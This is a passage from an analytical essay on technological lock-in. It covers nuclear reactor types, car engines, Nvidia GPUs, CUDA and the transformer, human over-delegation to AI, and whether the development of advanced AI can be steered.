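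These trials are real evidence against Cowan, but they were lopsided. Of the 13 completed plants that Gillespie and colleagues list under the demonstration programme, eight used light water. Each of the other five was the only one of its type:

| Type of reactor | Completed plants |
|---|---|
| Light water (boiling or pressurised) | Yankee Rowe, Dresden, Elk River, LaCrosse, Big Rock Point, Pathfinder, San Onofre, Haddam Neck |
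| Sodium-graphite | Hallam |
| Fast breeder | Fermi |
| Organic-moderated | Piqua |
| Heavy water | Carolinas-Virginia Tube Reactor |
| High-temperature gas-cooled | Peach Bottom |

Safety and technical problems kept the Fermi reactor from ever entering commercial operation. Pathfinder, a boiling-water reactor that also superheated its steam, never entered commercial operation either because it proved too difficult to run. Its failure did little harm to light water because several other light-water plants worked, but a rival design with only one plant had no such protection. First attempts at complicated machines often fail, so a single failure is weak evidence about how good a design would become after ten attempts.

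A simple story about the Navy doesn't explain Europe's experience as well. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes a history by Bupp and Derian, which describes a 15-year effort by Britain and France to make gas-graphite reactors the world's standard. The last sale was to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered the design. It lost despite both governments' support and an early lead in civilian power. Either light water was better for most buyers, or the American lead in development outweighed everything the Europeans could do. The sales record fits both explanations. Canada's heavy-water reactor survived as the only potential competitor to light water, so the market hadn't closed completely.

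### How quickly the window closed

The American orders are the best evidence that buyers committed before they knew much. In 1963 General Electric began offering complete boiling-water plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon did the same with pressurised-water plants. The two companies lost heavily on the 14 plants they sold this way, but the low prices convinced other buyers that the technology was mature. In the year and a half after the offers ended in 1966, electricity companies ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the electricity companies had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity before the first full-scale plants were running.

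Arthur's model leaves out this kind of pricing, in which the owners of a technology pay to give it an early lead. By then, though, the contest was mostly between two types of light water reactor, because the commission had already narrowed the choice of designs. A government that wanted to keep other designs alive would have had to act before 1963, when even light water reactors had little commercial experience.

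Federal support also shortened the window without favouring light water by name. In 1957 Congress capped what a nuclear plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. General Electric and Westinghouse had both told Congress that they wouldn't sell commercial reactors without such protection. The lowest estimate that Gillespie and colleagues use puts the cap's value at about $14 billion up to 2005, slightly more than the $12.7 billion of known federal spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972 (both in 2010 dollars). The cap applied to any design, but a subsidy for the whole market helps whichever design is ready to sell. In Arthur's terms, it makes buyers arrive sooner, which leaves less time to learn about the alternatives.

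Waiting would have done harm too. American demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year between 1963 and 1975. At that rate, demand would have risen by about 40% during a five-year pause to study the first plants, and companies would probably have met much of it by burning coal.

Construction costs don't fit Cowan's explanation well. If light water had enjoyed strong increasing returns, later plants should have been cheaper. Instead, plants completed after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones, so falling construction costs can't have kept light water in the lead. Gillespie and colleagues list several likely causes of the increase, including new safety rules, larger and more complex designs, and inexperienced buyers, about half of whom bought only one reactor. Light water may still have benefited from trained engineers, established suppliers and regulators who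 understood it, and expected savings can attract orders even if they never arrive.

The case is good evidence that early military spending can shape a civilian market, and that orders for a technology can grow faster than experience with it. It is weaker evidence that the choice of reactor was a mistake, because nobody developed the rival reactors far enough to compare them.

### Clean and dirty car engines

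The petrol engine may have owed its position to a brief early advantage. Arthur reported that it seems to have gained its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol engines and produced them in volume. Arthur cited a 1970 NASA study that judged a steam car feasible at about the same weight and fuel cost as a petrol car, though he advised caution about such engineering claims.

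A government that wants to replace the petrol engine has to influence inventors as well as buyers. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two co-authors set out the theory, known as *directed technical change*, in 2012. In their model, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology, depending on which pays more. A more advanced technology has a larger market and gives scientists more to build on, but its products are cheaper, which reduces the reward for improving them. If customers readily substitute one technology for the other, the first two effects outweigh the price effect, and scientists work on whichever technology is already ahead.

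Let $A_c$ and $A_d$ be the productivity of clean and dirty technology. If both are equally easy to improve and each advance is small, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is approximately

$$\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of machines in production, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly customers respond to price differences. With $\alpha = 1/3$ and $\varepsilon = 3$, the exponent is 4/3. If clean technology is half as productive as dirty, clean research earns 40% as much, and the government has to multiply the reward for clean research by 2.5 to make the two equally attractive. If dirty technology pulls further ahead, so that clean is a fifth as productive, the multiple rises to 8.5.

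Once clean technology leads, the same force favours it and the support can end. The theory therefore supports strong but temporary intervention, and implies that delay makes the necessary push larger. Acemoglu and his co-authors favoured combining a carbon tax, which reduces pollution now, with research subsidies, which change what scientists work on. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, so that customers can't easily replace one technology with the other, the exponent is negative and research shifts to the less advanced technology without intervention.

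Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, looked for these effects in the car industry. They classed firms' patents from 80 countries over several decades as dirty if they were for internal combustion engines, and clean if they were for electric, hybrid or hydrogen vehicles. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, tended to patent more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to patent the type of technology they had patented before, and the type with a larger general stock of knowledge to draw on.

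Together these results imply that a fuel tax leads firms to produce more clean inventions right away, which makes further clean inventions more likely in later years. Each year without the tax adds to the knowledge of dirty technologies that later policy has to overcome. Aghion and colleagues simulated how much carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technologies to overtake dirty ones.

The response to fuel prices is the more convincing result, because governments set fuel taxes mostly for reasons unrelated to one carmaker's research plans. The influence of a firm's own history is harder to establish. A company with excellent battery chemists might file clean patents every year even if its earlier patents didn't lead to the later ones. Patents also measure what firms invent, which may be very different from what drivers buy.

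A fuel tax partly avoids the problem of the blind giant. Officials only have to know that burning petrol does harm, and can leave carmakers to discover whether batteries, hydrogen or something else should replace it. But the tax is not completely neutral, because the clean option with the largest head start is likely to benefit most.

Recent sales suggest that the petrol engine's position was strong but not permanent. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that more than 17 million electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, were sold in 2024. They made up more than a fifth of new car sales but only about 4% of cars on the road. If petrol were still locked in, we would expect their share of sales to be lower than their share of cars on the road. Government support explains some of the difference, as do batteries that manufacturers had first improved for phones and laptops.

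The harder test is whether demand holds up when the support ends. The United States ended its federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric cars at the end of September 2025. Sales reached a record in the preceding quarter and fell sharply in October. Many people had hurried to buy before the deadline, so the fall exaggerates how much demand depended on the credit. In China, where electric cars made up almost half of new sales in 2024, the agency found that two-thirds of those sold were already cheaper than comparable petrol cars before any purchase subsidy. Even without further support, a Chinese buyer choosing on price alone would often pick the electric car, but many American buyers still needed support.

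## Applying the tests to AI chips, software and model designs

Most leading AI systems run one kind of model, the transformer, on one kind of chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia makes most of these GPUs, and programmers control them through Nvidia's software, CUDA. The transformer, the GPU and CUDA each make the others more useful. It is hard to judge whether this amounts to lock-in, because some of Nvidia's biggest customers now design their own chips.

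### How the transformer, the GPU and CUDA support each other

A language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. Earlier language models read a passage one token at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares all the tokens in a passage with each other at once. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and stacks them into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It then calculates

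$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each key. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how relevant each token is to every other token. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each token then receives a weighted average of the values.

Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which breaks down into a huge number of small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. GPUs do this well because Nvidia first built them to draw video game graphics (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*). CUDA lets programmers use the same chips for other calculations. But code written for CUDA can't run on other companies' GPUs without substantial rewriting, according to *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (Abraham and Okoli, 2026).

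Chips, software and model designs reinforce one another. The success of transformers gave Nvidia a reason to add circuits for them to its Hopper chips in 2022, which made transformers cheaper to run than designs that couldn't use those circuits. As more programmers learn CUDA, companies have more reason to buy Nvidia's chips, and each new chip gives programmers more reason to learn CUDA. David's three conditions all apply: the parts have to fit together, the system improves as more people use it, and nobody can easily recover what they spent learning CUDA and writing code for it.

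### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term *hardware lottery* in a 2020 essay to describe cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example was neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks performed poorly on the processors of the time and became successful only when researchers began training them on GPUs.

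Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to today's models in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*. They argue that the most popular machine-learning methods rely on matrix multiplication because methods that suit GPUs are easier to scale up and so get better results. They want engineers to design chips and algorithms together, using the natural behaviour of circuits to do part of the calculation. Half of them work for Normal Computing, a company in this field, and so have an interest in the conclusion.

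They also explain why such a chip would struggle to displace the GPU. If it can speed up only a fraction $x$ of a program's running time, the whole program can run at most $1/(1-x)$ times faster. Even if $x$ were 80% and the chip did that part instantly, the program would run only five times faster.

Inventors of new model designs tend to adapt them to the GPU, even when they hope for different hardware. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a network whose parts interact only with their neighbours. This design might suit future chips, but the network is trained as an ordinary image-processing network so that it runs fast on GPUs. Makers of rival typewriters did much the same when they offered QWERTY as an option.

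Seol (2026, *The Giant Hippocampus*) goes further and calls the transformer the path of least resistance, which researchers mistook for a discovery about intelligence. Seol's main evidence is that human brain regions with different functions have different structures. This is weak evidence about AI, because a single design might work well for text, images and sound even if evolution produced several in the brain.

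The main recent challenge comes from *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026), which compares the history of four families of image-generating models with the chips released between 2012 and 2025. It concludes that researchers chose models for their image quality and that chipmakers adapted afterwards. One reason is that a new chip takes two or three years to develop, so investing in it makes sense only if people will still use the same kind of model when it is ready.

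The move to *diffusion models* from 2020 is the best evidence for their view. The previous leaders, generative adversarial networks, produced an image in a single pass. Diffusion models start with random noise and remove it step by step, which can take hundreds of passes. If ease of computation had decided which design led, the older one should have stayed ahead.

But both designs run on GPUs, so this contest can't show what happened to ideas that GPUs handle badly. Tselepi and colleagues also concede that GPUs suited the early image models by accident, which is what Hooker means by a lottery. They mention a 2012 system that needed 16,000 CPU cores to classify images. A year later, another system did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. In 2014 IBM introduced TrueNorth, a chip that imitated a million neurons on 70 milliwatts, but none of the four model families was built around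 chips like it.

Hardware has certainly shaped the details of the transformer. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and rereads them for each new one. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this store in bytes as

$$4 \times L \times h \times d \times n,$$

for $L$ layers, $h$ sets of keys and values per layer, $d$ numbers in each key or value, and $n$ tokens. For Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, a text of about 130,000 tokens would need 69 gigabytes, five times as much as the model itself. Llama 3 8B has a quarter as many sets of keys and values, so it needs only 17 gigabytes. Patel and Singh describe a series of such changes, each of which reduces the data that the chip has to move, and call it a hardware-driven trajectory.

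There is therefore strong evidence that GPUs favoured the transformer, but only weak evidence that a better design lost, because nobody has trained the neglected designs at a comparable scale on chips that suit them. Like the reactor types that had only one demonstration plant each, these designs have not been tested enough to judge.

### Whether Nvidia's lead is a lock-in

Nvidia shipped 62.5% of new AI computing power between April and June 2026, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported in Hindustan Times. Google had 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and Huawei 3.2%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that these estimates use the chips' theoretical speed, and that the true number of chips could easily be a third lower or 50% higher. Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026) puts Nvidia's share higher, at 70% to 90% of the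 chips used for AI, but adds that this share has been slipping for about a year.

According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's share has been at least 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025. The share has neither risen, as it would if the market were tipping towards Nvidia, nor fallen steeply, as it would if buyers were abandoning the company.

In Arthur's model, lock-in begins when even people who naturally prefer the rival technology start buying the leading one. Google hasn't reached that point with Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Google has also begun selling TPUs for use outside its cloud service. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) names Apple, Meta and Oracle among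 its customers, and quotes a forecast that sales will grow from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion in 2028.

Amazon is a more ambiguous case. Chen (2026) reports in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* that Amazon's chip business brings in more than $25 billion a year, and that its chief executive has said it may sell its Trainium chips to data centres it doesn't run. But according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*, Amazon also plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years. Many customers who rent Amazon's computers have software written for CUDA, so Amazon has to offer Nvidia's chips even if it would rather sell its own.

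A shortage of chips makes all these figures harder to interpret, and Nvidia's hold on its customers harder to judge. Nvidia can't meet the demand for its processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and its rivals. When every company can sell all the chips it can get, market shares partly reflect who reserved the most factory capacity. If Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs were both plentiful, some customers might switch from one to the other, in either direction.

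### Who can afford to leave

Portable software, which runs on several makers' GPUs, often reaches only 50% to 80% of the speed of code written for a particular chip, according to Abraham and Okoli. Suppose a rival's chip costs a fraction $c$ as much as Nvidia's for the same theoretical speed, and that a company's software achieves a fraction $e$ of what specially written code would. If the company now spends $S$ a year on computing, switching saves

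$$S\left(1 - \frac{c}{e}\right).$$

With $c = 0.6$ and $e = 0.8$, it saves 25%. With $e = 0.5$, its costs rise by 20%, even though the chips are much cheaper.

The company also has to pay to adapt its software. If this costs $5 million and the saving is 25%, a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing recovers the cost in about a week. One that spends $10 million a year needs two years, by which time it may want newer chips. So we should expect the largest users to switch first, and the list of TPU customers fits this. Their switch also helps smaller users, because the large users have by then paid to fix the software.

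The most important recent fix concerns PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta started in 2016. UA.News' *Google open-sources TorchTPU to run PyTorch on its AI chips* repeats an estimate that developers use PyTorch in 85% of AI applications. Google's first attempt to run PyTorch on TPUs, in 2020, required programmers to rewrite parts of their code and fell behind as PyTorch changed. In October 2026 Google released a replacement, TorchTPU, developed with Meta.

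TorchTPU is a gateway like the railways' third rail. Simpson (2026) says in *Introducing TorchTPU* that moving a model should take little more than changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the code, and that the developers checked this on the 5,000 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Meta already uses TorchTPU for some of its main services, and TPUs reached 52% of their theoretical speed in one training test, according to Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026). Amazon released a similar tool for Trainium a day before Google did.

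A model that runs on a new chip may still run slowly, because its designers chose its dimensions for GPUs. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that its team often sees models that fix the size of each attention unit at 64, whereas current TPUs work best at 128 or 256. Changing that number means changing the model itself. The most heavily tuned pieces of code, called kernels, also remain specific to the TPU, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes, so a company that invests in them takes on a new switching cost.

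Abraham and Okoli propose a more radical way out of lock-in, a common instruction set that every GPU maker could adopt. They identified ten basic features that GPUs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple share. In six tests on two chips, programs limited to these features ran about as fast as programs that used each maker's special features, except for one that reached 62.5% of the speed. But on Nvidia's chip, the matrix multiplication program they wrote for comparison ran at about 9% of the speed of Nvidia's library. The tests are therefore weak evidence about the highly tuned code that gives CUDA much of its value.

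These exits make users less dependent on Nvidia by making them more dependent on PyTorch. TPU users once had good reason to learn JAX, Google's own toolkit, but now they have less reason to learn anything except PyTorch. The inventor of a better toolkit would have to win over users who can already run PyTorch on several kinds of chip.

### Rivals to the transformer

The transformer's main weakness is that long texts take a lot of computation, because doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons. *Linear attention* and *state-space models*, such as Mamba (2023), avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. They use much less memory, but the summary can lose details that a transformer could look up.

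Several companies now combine the two approaches. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, a hybrid in which three out of every four layers use linear attention. Only the fourth needs a store of keys and values that grows with the text, which makes the store up to 75% smaller. Moonshot AI reported that the model generated text up to six times faster at a length of a million tokens, and performed better than a comparable model that used full attention in every layer. Alibaba used a similar mixture in Qwen3.5, a much larger model with 397 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). SemiAnalysis has tested that model on TPUs through TorchTPU, so developers can move away from both the pure transformer and Nvidia's chips at once.

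By contrast, MiniMax, another Chinese company, used linear attention in most layers of its MiniMax-01 models in January 2025 but returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers explained that the hybrid had done worse on complicated reasoning at larger scale, and that the software for linear attention was less mature. A weakness in reasoning would be a good reason to prefer the transformer regardless of which design had caught on first. Immature software is a sign of path dependence, because it would improve if more people used it.

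The leading American companies publish little about the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't measure what share of them are transformers. The published hybrids show that developers can replace much of the attention mechanism and still get competitive results. But these hybrids are closely related to the transformer, and their computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well. A design that ran badly on GPUs would be much harder to make competitive.

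### When people stop checking the results

People can also get locked in to a way of using AI, whatever chip or model it runs on. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's payoff to people who choose how carefully to check an AI system's work. If $n$ people already follow practice A, following it pays

$$U_A(n) = \frac{P_A(n)}{C_A} + r\,n,$$

where $P_A$ is the quality of the results, $C_A$ is the effort required, and $r$ is the gain from each other person who works the same way. Delegating without checking takes little effort, which makes it attractive. The change from Arthur is that quality falls as more people delegate, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the skill to spot them.

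Hila describes three possible outcomes. In *delegation lock-in*, careful users stop checking because they can't keep up with everyone else. In *stratified assurance*, a lasting minority continues to check. In *high-integrity provenance*, employers and other institutions require people to check results and record where they came from.

The formula doesn't always lead to lock-in. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, delegating takes one unit of effort and gives quality $10 - 0.05n$, while checking always has a payoff of 8. If $r = 0.01$, the payoff from delegating is $10 - 0.04n$, which drops below 8 once more than 50 people delegate, so the group settles with about half delegating and half checking. If $r = 0.06$, the payoff from delegating is $10 + 0.01n$, so everybody delegates. Quality falls from 10 to 5, but each person's payoff rises to 11, so nobody is worse off by their own measure.

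Hila calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had checked. This is only true if delegation also harms the people who still check, perhaps because they have to use their colleagues' faulty reports. If delegating yields $10 - 0.04n$ and checking yields $9 - 0.04n$, everyone delegates and gets 6, when they could all have had 9. Hila describes this kind of pressure in words but leaves it out of the formula.

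There is some evidence that people lose skills when they delegate tasks to AI. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam, taken without it, than those who had practised without a chatbot. Most of the harm disappeared when the chatbot gave hints instead of answers.

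Neither study tested whether quality falls as *other people* delegate more, and neither measured $r$. The formula also leaves out improvements in the AI systems, which could raise quality faster than careless use lowers it. Delegation lock-in is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that nobody has yet tested properly.

### Whether AI narrows or widens the search for alternatives

AI could also affect how locked in other fields become by changing what researchers look for. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) compares science to a search that always takes the steepest nearby improvement and so gets stuck on a local peak. Mabrok thinks AI could help scientists explore distant alternatives but could also strengthen the lock-in. The comparison is hard to test because nobody can measure how good the best possible theory would be. It also implies that small changes to current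 theories no longer help much, which is untrue of fast-moving fields.

The best measurement so far suggests a modest narrowing of scientific research. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers in a study published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics and led to 22% less engagement between scientists. So scientists may have a personal reason to adopt tools that make science as a whole less varied.

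The study can't show how much of this was due to AI. Researchers who use AI need plenty of data, and they might have chosen the same well-studied topics without AI. Most of the papers also predate AI systems that can carry out long research tasks on their own, so the effect may be different now.

A result from 2026 shows that AI can overturn expert expectations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent of matrix multiplication from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which means multiplying two very large $n$-by-$n$ tables takes about $n^{2.25}$ steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI had published the faster method in October, that outside researchers have since re-proved it, and that the November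 paper added the proof that no method can do better.

This is strong evidence that AI can get past a mistaken expectation, but weaker evidence about the breadth of research, because mathematicians had been asking this question for more than fifty years. It also has no immediate bearing on GPUs, because the exponent describes how the work grows for very large tables, and a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at the sizes AI models use.

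AI affects lock-in more directly when it writes code. Google is testing AI agents that help programmers move PyTorch models to TPUs and find faults. If such agents cut the cost of adapting software in the earlier example from $5 million to $500,000, the company that spends $10 million a year would recover that cost in about ten weeks instead of two years, and smaller users could switch as well.

AI can also make it easier to design a rival chip. Amazon says AI agents designed some key circuits of its next Trainium chip in about a week, work that used to take engineers months, and made the circuits nearly 30% more energy-efficient (reported by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *AWS re:Invent 登場 Trainium4與3SR雙晶片+代理式資安受矚目*, 2026). The agents ran on Trainium chips, so a company that already has good chips may gain the most.

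AI coding tools can also strengthen whatever is already popular, because they learn from existing code. In *LLMs Love Python*, Twist and colleagues (2025) asked several language models to start software projects for which Python, the most common language in AI, was a poor choice. The models still chose Python 58% of the time. Programmers can ask for another language, but beginners may not know they have a reason to.

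Companies that use AI to switch chips more cheaply may also become more dependent on that AI's supplier. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI takes over writing and testing software, control over the means of producing it becomes a new source of path dependence. A company whose engineers can no longer maintain its code without a particular AI system could change its chips in a week and still be unable to change its AI supplier. The risk is smaller if the company keeps its own tests and specifications, because it can then give the same work to a competing system and compare the results.

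## Judging whether the course of advanced AI can be steered

Developers can switch chips or redesign the transformer without changing where AI as a whole is heading. Steering that course means influencing whether advanced AI (systems that could do nearly all the work people now do) is built, when it is built, what kind is built, or whose rules it is built under. Each of these depends on different conditions, so people may be able to steer some of them and not others.

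| Question | Choices matter little if | Choices matter a lot if |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | Many groups can build it, and those that do gain a large advantage | A few groups control something essential and can agree not to use it |
| When | Several rivals are equally close | One group is far ahead, or its rivals depend on its work |
| Which kind | One kind beats all the others by a wide margin | Several kinds perform about equally well |
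| Whose rules | Any country that imposes rules falls behind | Countries can enforce rules at a modest cost |

People arguing about AI often answer one question and then assume the same answer applies to related questions. Even if somebody is certain to build advanced AI, the date isn't necessarily fixed. And a government that delays one model by a month hasn't shown that it could prevent the technology.

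### The case that the course is already set

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest case that people can't choose the course of AI. Its three authors founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong.

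They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon makes the invention, and often several people do. Societies that have never met also arrive at similar technologies, which suggests to them that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They say people can hold back a technology if it has good substitutes, but not if it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They conclude that AI will eventually replace human workers in virtually every job, and that people can choose only whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

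They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from the valley floor. In terms of a fitness landscape, this assumes one dominant peak and selection strong enough to drive everyone towards it. But water that follows the path of least resistance can still end up in different places. Rain that falls just west of North America's Continental Divide runs towards the Pacific, while rain that falls a few metres to the east runs away from it.

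### What independent invention shows

Barnett and colleagues give examples of people making the same discovery or invention at nearly the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and solitary discoveries were the ones that needed explaining.

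The time between the first inventor and the second is a rough estimate of how much later the invention would have come without the first. For these inventions it was a year at most, so no single inventor could have delayed them for long.

A simple model shows what this implies for an AI company that leaves the field. Suppose $n$ equally good teams work independently, and each succeeds at an average rate of $h$ times a year. The first success comes after $1/(nh)$ years on average, and if one team leaves, the wait grows by

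$$\frac{1}{(n-1)h} - \frac{1}{nh} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)h}.$$

If each team would take ten years alone, losing one of ten teams adds about six weeks, while losing one of two adds five years. AI may be closer to the two-team case than the determinists suggest, since two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the most advanced work, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But their rivals have already made some progress, so five years would be far too high an estimate of the delay if one of the two left.

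Bell and Gray also lived in the same country and drew on the same science. Their near-tie shows that the telephone followed quickly from what people knew in the 1870s, but it is no evidence that people would have known the same things by then if earlier history had gone differently.

Isolated societies are more informative. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, money, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. This is good evidence that large farming societies tend to develop certain broad functions. We can learn little from it about variants, and even less about institutions, since two societies can both have tax officials and differ completely in who pays, who decides, and what happens to people who refuse.

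Luke Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that the convergence was patchier than Barnett and colleagues imply. He has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models for individual users. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel as an independent invention, but Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and never on carts. A shortage of draught animals doesn't explain why they had no wheelbarrows, especially as the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than 60 miles long.

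The absence of the wheelbarrow in the Americas before the Spanish arrived is strong evidence against the claim that useful inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. But this difference from the Old World disappeared after the Spanish brought carts and animals to pull them, so it is an example of a very long delay rather than of an alternative that survived competition.

### How strong the selection is

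Barnett and colleagues expect any nation that rejects AI to fall far behind quickly. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size and grow at rates $g_1$ and $g_2$. The slower one falls to half the size of the faster one after

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln\left(\dfrac{1+g_1}{1+g_2}\right)}$$

years. If advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year and a country without it grows at 2%, this takes about nine years. Few governments would accept that.

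Suppose instead that both countries adopt advanced AI, but one chooses a kind of AI, or a set of rules for it, that gives 9% growth instead of 10%. Its economy would take 76 years to fall to half the size of the other's. The competitive pressure that makes abstaining nearly impossible may therefore be too weak to determine which version of the technology a country adopts. The growth rates are invented, and a military advantage could matter much sooner than an economic one, but the contrast between abstaining and choosing a slower version doesn't depend on the exact figures.

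The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in a 2015 article on technological determinism that scholars who emphasise technology's own momentum and scholars who emphasise social choice can both be right, mainly because they work at different scales. Over centuries and across whole societies, economic and military competition eliminates arrangements that don't keep up. Within one industry over ten years, people's interests and beliefs have much more room to shape a technology. If this mechanism is right, the course of a technology should be easier to change where competition is weak or where competitors can agree to limit it.

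### Technologies that people have held back

Barnett and colleagues list several failed attempts to restrain technology. Catholic monarchies censored printing presses but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

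In each case a government was trying to contain information, which is easy to copy. A trained AI model is also easy to copy, because it is a file of numbers called *weights*. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because few factories can make them and they can't be copied like a file.

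Nuclear weapons are Barnett and colleagues' main example of a technology too useful to give up. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Nobody prevented the invention, but treaties, inspections and alliances greatly limited how many countries have the weapons. This worked partly because American protection gave some countries a substitute for a bomb of their own, which fits Barnett and colleagues' rule.

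One theory holds that people will develop any technology that gives a country a decisive advantage. Its proponents say human cloning is little evidence against it, because cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. Drago replies that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since its proponents can call a technology decisive if people develop it and deny that it was if they don't. He is partly right. The theory makes a prediction only if someone specifies in advance how large and how quick the advantage has to be.

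Biological weapons show how hard it can be to judge whether a technology can be steered. The United States renounced them in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly expanded its programme. Determinists can cite the Soviet expansion and their critics the American renunciation, but neither side knows how useful the weapons would have been in a war.

Drago's preferred example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for decades before it could compete with fossil fuels. He overstates its success by saying it provides close to half of all electricity. In 2024, renewables made up nearly half of the world's generating capacity but produced only about a third of its electricity. Even so, this is a clear case of deliberate support changing which kind of technology people use, though it doesn't show that anyone could have persuaded the world to do without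 electricity.

### One person's decision

Another reply to the determinists is that a single decision has sometimes mattered enormously. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, it might have led to a nuclear war that prevented today's AI industry from developing.

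This is a good objection to the claim that the course of civilisation is fixed, but much weaker evidence that people can steer it. To steer, people need to know which way an action will push events, and this is harder the more the outcome depends on small accidents. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely, and an official can take an action that determines which one happens. If the action has the intended effect with probability $q$, the chance of the good outcome becomes $q$. At $q = 0.5$, the action determines the outcome but doesn't make the good one any more likely.

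Drago's examples of deliberate pushes are closer to what steering requires. The Apollo programme put people on the moon long before any market would have paid for it, and created an early market for integrated circuits. Google published its transformer research when it could have kept it secret, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return. These choices probably made today's AI arrive sooner. They are evidence that determined people can change when a technology arrives, but they all sped technology up. Slowing it down is harder because everyone else has to cooperate.

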